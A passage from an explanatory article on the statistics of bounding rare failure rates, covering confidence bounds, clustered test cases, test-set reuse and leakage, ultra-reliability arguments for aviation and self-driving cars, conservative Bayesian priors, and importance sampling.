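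The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not how likely the bound is to be correct for a particular system. If a system's true failure rate is 0.4%, a test of 1,000 cases will find no failures about 1.8% of the time, and the 0.3% bound will then be wrong. If vendors discard tests that found failures, buyers who see only the remaining results will see wrong bounds more often than the 95% level implies.

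The rule also shows how many tests a claim requires. To support the claim that a model misses a treatable cancer in at most one of every 2,000 patients, an evaluator needs about 6,000 patients without a miss. Even a model that misses a cancer in one of every 4,000 patients, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 patients without a miss. An evaluator who allows for one miss needs about 9,500 patients. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million would require three million tests without a failure, which is rarely practical.

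### When a test finds some failures

The same reasoning works if the test finds k failures. The bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which software computes directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 3 failures in 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.77%, more than twice the measured rate of 0.3%.

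Published 95% intervals are often two-sided, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 3 failures in 1,000 tests, the two-sided 95% interval is 0.06% to 0.87%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.77% because it is a 97.5% upper bound.

For the 2 failures in 200 road images described earlier, the bound is 3.1%. This is correctly above the test risk of 1.45%, but below the operational risk of 4.6% because the test had too few night images.

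### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. With a measured failure rate r̂, the usual two-sided 95% interval is:

r̂ ± 1.96 × √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n)

If the test finds no failures, r̂ is zero and so is the square root. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the system never fails, whether it included 10 cases or 10,000. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that repeatedly redraws cases from the test results, has the same flaw, since redrawing from 1,000 passes produces only passes.

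The formula is also unreliable when there are a few failures. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% and an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, so the expected number of failures is 3. A one-sided 95% upper bound, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, is zero if there are no failures and 0.26% if there is one. Both are below the true rate, and the combined probability of these two outcomes is about 20%, so the bound is wrong about 20% of the time when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. Using more tests does not necessarily help, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the expected number of failures, which can be small even in a large test. With 3,000 tests and a true rate of 0.1%, the expected number is again 3 and the bound is again wrong about 20% of the time.

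The Wilson bound corrects the main flaw. The usual formula calculates the chance error from the measured rate, whereas Wilson's calculates it from the candidate true rate. The bound is the value of p that solves:

p − r̂ = z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If n tests produce no failures, an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p = z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.645. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.27%. If the true rate is just above 0.27%, there is a 6.7% chance that all 1,000 tests pass, so the bound can be too low slightly more often than the intended 5%.

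A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, k failures in n tests give a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its 95th percentile equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k failures in n + 1 tests, so it is almost identical to the bound for n tests. Unlike with the Clopper–Pearson bound, the evaluator can say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below this limit, provided the prior is reasonable.

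The prior matters most when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which lowers the limit for 1,000 tests without a failure from 0.30% to 0.19%. If the true rate were 0.2%, all 1,000 tests would pass 13.5% of the time, so the 0.19% limit would be too low far more often than the intended 5%. An evaluator who uses the Jeffreys prior is relying partly on a prior belief that very low rates are plausible, and should say so.

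| One-sided 95% upper bound from 1,000 tests | 0 failures | 1 failure | 3 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.26% | 0.58% | 1.52% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.45% | 0.75% | 1.67% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% | 1.69% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% | 1.69% |

### What simulations show about small tests

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods on simulated tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets. They then measured each method's coverage, which is how often its interval contained the true rate.

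With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse for smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In real results from a 20-question test of whether models could use software tools, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

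The shortfall of 2.5 points understates the problem for a system ready for release, because it is an average over failure rates from 0% to 100%, most of which are much higher than such a system's. At a true failure rate of 1%, a test of 100 cases finds no failures 37% of the time, and the usual interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The simulation also favoured the Bayesian intervals because it drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that they assume, which guarantees that their average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with other distributions and with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

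Later work has mostly supported the main recommendation. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior for models that answer each question several times. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran new simulations for tests of fewer than 100 cases, and from the results also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results and strongly advises against bootstrapping. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same questions. Arawjo found that their Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 questions and that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage.

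Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals to Clopper–Pearson because Wilson's are narrower, which makes sense for comparing models. Someone who must guarantee a limit on a failure rate has good reason to choose Clopper–Pearson. Its chance of missing the true rate never exceeds the stated 5%, and after 1,000 tests with no failures its interval is only about 0.03 percentage points wider.

None of these methods corrects for mistakes in scoring. If another language model judges the answers and overlooks half of the failures, 1,000 apparent passes put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the actual failure rate, not 0.3%. Arawjo found that high agreement between a judge and human raters does not remove the problem. When the scores were ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was greatest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends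 having people label a random sample of the answers to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them.

### Losses other than 0 and 1

Some losses take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of statements in a summary that are false. The Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to them, but Hoeffding's inequality does. If the cases are independent and every loss lies between 0 and L, then with 95% confidence:

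risk ≤ average loss + L × √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

For losses up to 1 and 1,000 tests, the margin is √(3.00/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The inequality makes no other assumption about the losses, so the margin must be wide enough for losses that vary as much as possible. The inequality is therefore a poor choice for rare failures. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, it gives a bound of 3.9%, about 13 times the Clopper–Pearson bound. Reducing the margin to 0.3 percentage points would take about 166,000 tests.

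Large losses make the margin even wider. In the earlier example, where a missed pedestrian had a loss of 10,000, the margin for 1,000 tests is 387, while the riskier system's true risk was only 0.105. Bounding the rate of each kind of failure separately and multiplying each bound by that failure's loss works better. If the system missed no pedestrians in 1,000 tests, missed pedestrians contribute at most 0.3% × 10,000 = 30 to the risk. This is a large improvement, but the bound is still far too high to be useful.

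### When test cases resemble one another

All of these bounds assume that the test cases are independent. Testers of language models often break this assumption by writing a few templates and filling each with different names or details. A system that fails on one version of a template will probably fail on others.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference, and 1 if the prompts from a template always pass or fail together. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the sum of m results from one template contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². The total is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mσ² for independent results. The factor in brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect, gives the effective sample size:

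effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The test then provides as much information as about 95 independent prompts. If no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent prompts.

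Suppose that the system fails on half of the prompts from 6% of possible templates and never fails on prompts from the other templates. Its failure rate is 3%, and the correlation between results within a template is about 0.5. A random set of 50 templates has a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of including none of the templates that produce failures, in which case all 1,000 prompts pass.

More prompts per template would hardly help. Increasing them from 20 to 100 for each of the 50 templates would raise the total from 1,000 to 5,000 but the effective sample size only from 95 to 99. Using 100 templates with 10 prompts each would keep the total at 1,000 and raise the effective sample size to 182, which would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%.

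The formula is only approximate when a test finds no failures, because the chance of that result depends on more than the correlation. An evaluator can avoid relying on the formula by counting templates instead of prompts. If the 50 templates are a random sample and none produced a failure, the zero-failure formula with n = 50 gives a bound of 5.8%. This bound holds no matter how strongly the prompts within a template are correlated.

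### How much clustering matters in real tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three real tests of language models. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage of text. MGSM contains mathematics problems translated into ten languages. Miller calculated the usual standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, and then a clustered one:

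clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than SE. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the adjusted standard error to SE.

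| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

If every passage in DROP had the same number of questions, its ratio would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, so the value in the template example is realistic. RACE-H loses little because it has only three or four questions per passage.

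Miller's formula works best with many groups and many failures. In their simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was too low for small tests. If a test has no failures, every score equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero. The usual formula has the same flaw. A test without failures also provides no data on how failures are correlated, so the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other results.

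Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this approach on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. In samples of 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which made the 100 problems from 10 templates about as informative as 13 independent ones.

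Qiu estimated the correlation from problems based on 15 other questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. For 10 templates, this made the intervals 2.8 times as wide and restored coverage to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85% coverage, because 10 templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ.

Clustering had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in 12 software projects. The typical correlation within a project was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The correlation varied considerably between systems, and Qiu cautions that a value estimated for one model may not apply to another. These correlations also come from tests that models often failed. Failures that occur once in a thousand uses could be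 more or less clustered, so an evaluator whose test found no failures should try several values of ρ.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. Miller works through an example in which prompts vary evenly in difficulty from 0% to 100%. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts then give as much information as single answers to 250 prompts, and even unlimited answers to the same 100 would give only as much as single answers to 300. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. NIST notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. Evaluators can measure benchmark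 accuracy as precisely as they like by collecting more answers to the same questions, but they need generalised accuracy to assess operational risk, because that risk depends on cases outside the test.

### Choosing a model on the test set

The bounds also assume that the evaluator chose the model before seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and reports only the best. If every model has a true failure rate of 0.5%, each has a 0.7% chance of having no failures in the test. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 has no failures is about 49%. The ordinary bound for that model would be 0.3%, below its true rate.

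The standard correction is the union bound, which relies on the fact that the chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5% for 100 models, the developer allows each a 0.05% chance of error. Hoeffding's margin then becomes:

√(ln(100/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 6.2 percentage points

This compares with 3.9 points for one model. If the best model has no failures, the same correction raises the zero-failure bound from 0.30% to 0.76%. The correction grows slowly because the number of models appears inside a logarithm, but that number has to include every model the developer tried, even those left out of the report.

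### When earlier results shape later models

The simple union bound does not cover a model that the developer built in response to earlier test results. Such adaptive reuse can have a much larger effect than the bound allows for. Suppose that each of 1,000 test questions has a yes-or-no answer. A developer submits 100 sets of random answers, each correct on about half the questions, and sees their scores. The developer then reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and combines all 100 sets by majority vote. The sets now average about 51.3% correct on the test questions, and the vote is correct on about 60%. On new questions, the vote would be correct about half the time.

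The 10-point error is larger than the 6.2-point margin because the union bound counted only the 100 original sets. A valid bound would have to count every combination the developer might have produced. Each set could have been reversed or not, which gives 2^100 combinations and a margin of 19 points.

Developers fix the failures that a test reveals and then run the same test again. A clean result on the second run shows that they fixed those cases, but it does not support a bound of 3/n on the operational failure rate, because they chose the changes to pass those particular cases.

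Two well-known proposals limit what developers can learn from each score. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that compares a model's results on the training data and the test data. It returns the training result if the two are close, and otherwise returns the test result with random noise added. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses public leaderboards. Its program publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous score. Few random submissions would clear the margin, so the majority-vote trick would gain very little. However, the guarantee is weaker, because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases rather than the square root.

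Reusing a test set may do much less damage in practice than in the worst case. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such damage in ImageNet, despite years of reuse. But their finding concerned accuracy differences of several percentage points, and a much smaller effect could invalidate a claim that a failure rate is below 0.3%. The safest course is to set aside cases that nobody uses during development and test the finished system on them once.

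### When test cases leak into training

A model can also do well because the test cases, or close copies of them, were in its training data. If half of 1,000 test cases leaked and the model passes those from memory, only the other 500 measure how it handles new cases. Zero failures would then bound its failure rate on new cases at 0.6%, not 0.3%. If the model fails 1% of the whole test, its failure rate on new cases is about 2%, assuming the leaked cases were no easier or harder than the rest. An evaluator who does not know which cases leaked cannot make this correction.

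Removing exact copies may not be enough. Qiu first separated the GSM-Symbolic templates at each difficulty level into two groups, one for estimating the correlation and one for checking the result. But many templates at different levels came from the same original question, so most of the original questions in the first group also had templates in the second. When Qiu separated the data by original question instead, the main results were almost unchanged, though for a score based on 16 attempts at each problem, the coverage of the widened intervals for 10 templates fell from 80% to 76%.

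Keeping the test cases secret is a more reliable protection. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy keeps the cases out of training data, but developers who receive a score after every submission can still tune their models to the hidden cases.

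### From a failure rate to a number of failures

An operator may care less about the long-run failure rate than about how many failures to expect over the next few hundred uses. Suppose 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and the operator plans 500 uses. If the true rate is 0.3%, the expected number of failures is 1.5. The chance of 3 or fewer is about 93%, and the chance of 4 or fewer is about 98%, so the 95% limit is 4 failures. Four failures in 500 uses is a rate of 0.8%, which is well above the 0.3% bound but consistent with it.

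This calculation shows what could happen if the failure rate were as high as the bound. It is too pessimistic as a forecast because it combines an unfavourable rate with bad luck. A direct forecast treats the 1,000 tests and 500 uses as 1,500 cases in random order. If 3 of them are failures, the chance that all 3 fall among the last 500 is about (1/3)^3, or 3.7%. For 2 failures it is about 11%. The 95% limit after a clean test is therefore 2 failures in 500 uses, or 0.4%. If the test and the period of use were repeated many times, a clean test followed by 3 or more failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

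The same method shows how hard it is to forecast no failures at all. If exactly one failure occurs among n tests and m uses, the chance that it occurs in use is m/(n + m). This is 5% or less only if n is at least 19 times m. To forecast 500 uses without a failure at 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 9,500 tests without a failure. A thousand such tests are enough for only about 52 uses.

Over a million uses, almost all of the uncertainty about the number of failures comes from not knowing the failure rate. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, so the operator could see anywhere from no failures to about 3,000.

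## Claims that failures are very rare

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion uses requires about three billion tests without a failure. Showing that the rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many.

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. A single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to complete three billion hours of testing.

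The testing time needed also depends on how often the system receives input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), compared systems that are each allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure of a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. For a system that receives one input a month, the average wait would be 16 days. That system handles far fewer inputs per hour, so it can meet the same target with a much higher failure rate per input.

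### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered whether developers could shorten the testing by repairing faults as they found them. Reliability growth models fit a trend to the failure rates after successive repairs and extrapolate it. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would cause only one failure in about 10^14 inputs. For five other programs, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

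Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it did not.

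They also calculated how much confidence a test without failures can justify. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, by their definition of having no opinion, and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance that the system survives another s hours is then t/(t + s), so its chance of surviving as long again is 50%. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Someone who needs the same chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

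Software may still be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody can know a system is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time.

### Redundancy and track records

Engineers can build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for software. Three teams write separate programs, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run a second, this is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours.

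The calculation is valid only if programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and on no others, then each program has a failure rate of 0.1%. Independence predicts that a given pair will fail together on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on one in 10,000.

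Testing cannot rule out such a connection when joint failures are very rare. Suppose that each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years has about a 92% chance of including no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a rate of three system failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

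A developer's track record is limited evidence too. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded and the evaluator knows nothing else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the specification may not describe the world correctly.

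Looking back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that some people had used arguments like theirs to defend certifying software by good practice alone. They disagreed, because deciding which practices lead to the fewest accidents is a question about probabilities. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, so much of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

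### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study published by the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, testers would need:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

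A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to support a claim that deaths are very rare. Injuries are more common, so the same fleet could support the equivalent claim about reported injuries in two months, by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

Only a car much safer than a human driver is likely to complete the 275 million miles without a death. If the car's death rate equals the human rate, the expected number of deaths is three and the chance of none is 5%. A car that is 20% safer has a 9% chance of no deaths, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

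A slightly safer car will probably be involved in some deaths during such a test, and the evaluator then has to show that luck does not explain why there were so few. If H is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, the distance needed is:

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on how likely the test should be to detect a real improvement. It is 0.842 for an 80% chance and zero for a 50% chance. For a car that is 20% safer, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires 11 billion miles of driving. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 99, compared with 124 at the human rate.

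| What the test should show about deaths | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 20% improvement, 50% chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 years |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% improvement, 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | about 500 years |
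| 5% improvement, 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The last distance is large because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes the task look easier than it is. The rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because vehicle design improved, and could keep falling during the test drives.

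### What the mileage figures assume

These calculations assume that every mile carries the same chance of a death, that outcomes on different miles are independent, and that the software stays the same. A fleet can easily violate independence, because all its cars share the same software faults and many share the same weather. The miles then provide less information than the formula implies, as do test prompts written from a shared template.

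Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that developers can accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. Suppose a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles on quiet roads and 3 on busy ones. If customers drive equally on both, the operational rate is 1.6, well above the human rate. If 90% of the test miles are on quiet roads, the test rate is 0.48, and the car has a 27% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, compared with about 1% on the customers' mix of roads.

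Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, propose formal rules of safe driving as an alternative to counting miles. They think society will expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers, causing one death per billion hours, and estimate that showing this would take 30 billion miles. At that rate, one death is expected over 30 billion miles and the chance of none is about 37%, so 95% confidence would require about 90 billion miles without a death. They also think that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the count again.

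They doubt that simulators can solve the problem. A simulator may predict accidents correctly for one version of the driving software but not for the next. If the new version very rarely does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce their reaction, and showing that it does could be as hard as testing the car.

### Combining the test with earlier evidence

An evaluator usually knows something about a system before testing it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of this knowledge without requiring more detail than the evaluator can defend.

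Evaluators can rarely justify the exact shape of a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they instead state a partial belief, such as 90% confidence (θ) that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 (ε). The value of ε might be the developers' design target.

Infinitely many priors fit this belief, because the 90% probability can be spread anywhere from zero to ε and the other 10% anywhere above ε. If the evaluator wants to claim a failure rate of at most p, say 1 in 10,000, the method finds which of these priors gives the lowest confidence in that claim after n uses without a failure.

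A system with failure rate x survives n uses with probability (1 − x)^n. The least favourable prior therefore puts the whole 90% at exactly ε, because a system at that rate is less likely to survive the test than any better one. It puts the 10% just above p. Systems there violate the claim, but by so little that they survive more often than worse ones. Nothing lies between ε and p, where it would count in favour of the claim. Bayes' rule then gives:

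confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Every other prior that fits the belief gives at least this much confidence. A system with failure rate ε has a 92% chance of completing 8,300 uses without a failure, and one with failure rate p has a 43.6% chance. After 8,300 failure-free uses, the confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.920 / (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436), or 95%. Without the prior belief, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failure-free uses for the same confidence.

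The saving is large because the evaluator was already 90% confident. The odds in favour of the claim were at least 9 to 1 before the test and had to rise only to 19 to 1. Other starting points give very different results:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free uses needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

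If the prior confidence is below about 56%, the method requires more than the usual 30,000 uses. If it is 95%, the method requires no testing, so anyone reviewing such a claim should examine the prior at least as closely as the test. The method's 95% is also a Bayesian probability, so it does not mean the same thing as the 95% of the ordinary bound.

The prior belief also means that no number of failure-free uses can support a claim below ε, because it includes no reason to favour any rate below ε over ε itself. Claims just above ε require many failure-free uses. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, a claim of 1.1 in 100,000 takes about 750,000, compared with about 270,000 for the ordinary bound.

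Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND example. An evaluator who is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. RAND's figure was 275 million miles. An evaluator who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The advantage disappears if deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 deaths and 90% prior confidence, it would take 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They compare this with RAND's 5 billion miles, but that distance supports only the weaker claim that the rate is below 1.09. With a uniform prior, which closely matches the exact classical bound, the 0.872 claim would take 6.4 billion miles.

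Much of the remaining difference comes from an extra assumption about the lowest death rate the evaluator considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10^15 miles. Once there are deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at this lowest rate, because a car that safe would almost never be involved in 43 deaths. Raising this rate to one in 10^12 miles would reduce the 79 billion to about 45 billion. Without a lower limit, a single death would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. The method is therefore most useful when the test finds no failures.

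### When a cautious prior gives an optimistic answer

A prior that is least favourable for one question may be too favourable for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that evaluators who reuse such a prior will err towards optimism.

Suppose the evaluator again has 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but has seen only 1,000 uses without a failure and wants the highest expected failure rate consistent with this belief. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability at a rate of about 1 in 1,000. A system with that rate has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure, so it remains plausible after the test and raises the expected rate to 4.9 in 100,000.

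This prior overstates confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though it looks more cautious than one that puts the 10% at 1 in 10,000, because it assumes that bad systems are ten times worse. After only 1,000 uses, it gives 96% confidence in the limit. The correct guaranteed figure is 91%, and reaching 95% takes 8,300 uses. Very bad systems tend to fail early, so surviving even a short test removes much of the doubt about them, but much less of the doubt about systems that only just violate the limit.

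The evaluator can also make the reverse mistake. If the evaluator puts the 10% at 1 in 10,000 when calculating the expected failure rate after 1,000 uses, the result is 1.8 in 100,000 instead of 4.9. The evaluator therefore has to choose which quantity to estimate before finding the least favourable prior for it.

### What could justify the prior for a learned system

Developers cannot usually prove that a learned system is correct, so Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief largely on a separate safety system. A car might have a monitor that does not use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. The monitor's task is relatively simple, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that good engineering practice is evidence that a system has no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular figure. Such evidence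 suits a small monitor better than a large image classifier, which nobody expects to be perfect.

The evaluator still has to assign a probability to the belief. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar, similarly verified systems that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes among eight earlier systems would justify 90% before that reduction. But showing that just one earlier system had a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free uses. Systems already in wide use may have had that many, but the new system also has to resemble them, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. The problem is worse for learned systems, because retraining on new data can change where a model fails even if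 its design stays the same.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the system it protects. A monitor that stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres by one version of the driving software may stop fewer by the next version, which could make different mistakes. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a filter that blocks harmful replies. If the filter is a learned model, the evaluator needs evidence about its failures too.

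Another possible source is the record of disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the car. These are much more common than serious accidents, and their rate has tended to fall as the technology has improved. Zhao and colleagues advise against treating this trend as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss real danger, and they may become less alert as the car improves. A falling trend across many updates also doesn't show that the latest update made the car safer. Zhao and colleagues would accept a forecast from such data as a source of prior belief if developers removed the misleading events and showed that forecasts made by the same method with, say, 99% confidence had generally been correct. Researchers have rarely checked forecasts at such high confidence.

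## Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

Testing a system on ordinary cases is slow when failures are rare, because almost every case passes and adds very little information. If the evaluator controls how the cases are generated, as with a traffic simulator or a language model, importance sampling is faster. The evaluator generates cases that fail more often, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this.

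### Importance sampling step by step

1. Choose an altered sampling scheme under which failures are common.
2. Draw cases from it at random. For each one, record the density ratio, which is its probability in operation divided by its probability under the altered scheme.
3. Add up the density ratios of the cases that failed and divide by the total number of cases:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (weights of the failed cases)

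4. Check that a few large weights do not dominate the result.

Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and the evaluator wants to estimate that rate with a typical chance error of 10% of its value (a relative error of 10%). With ordinary cases, the relative error is about 1/√(expected number of failures), so the test needs about 100 failures, which takes a million cases.

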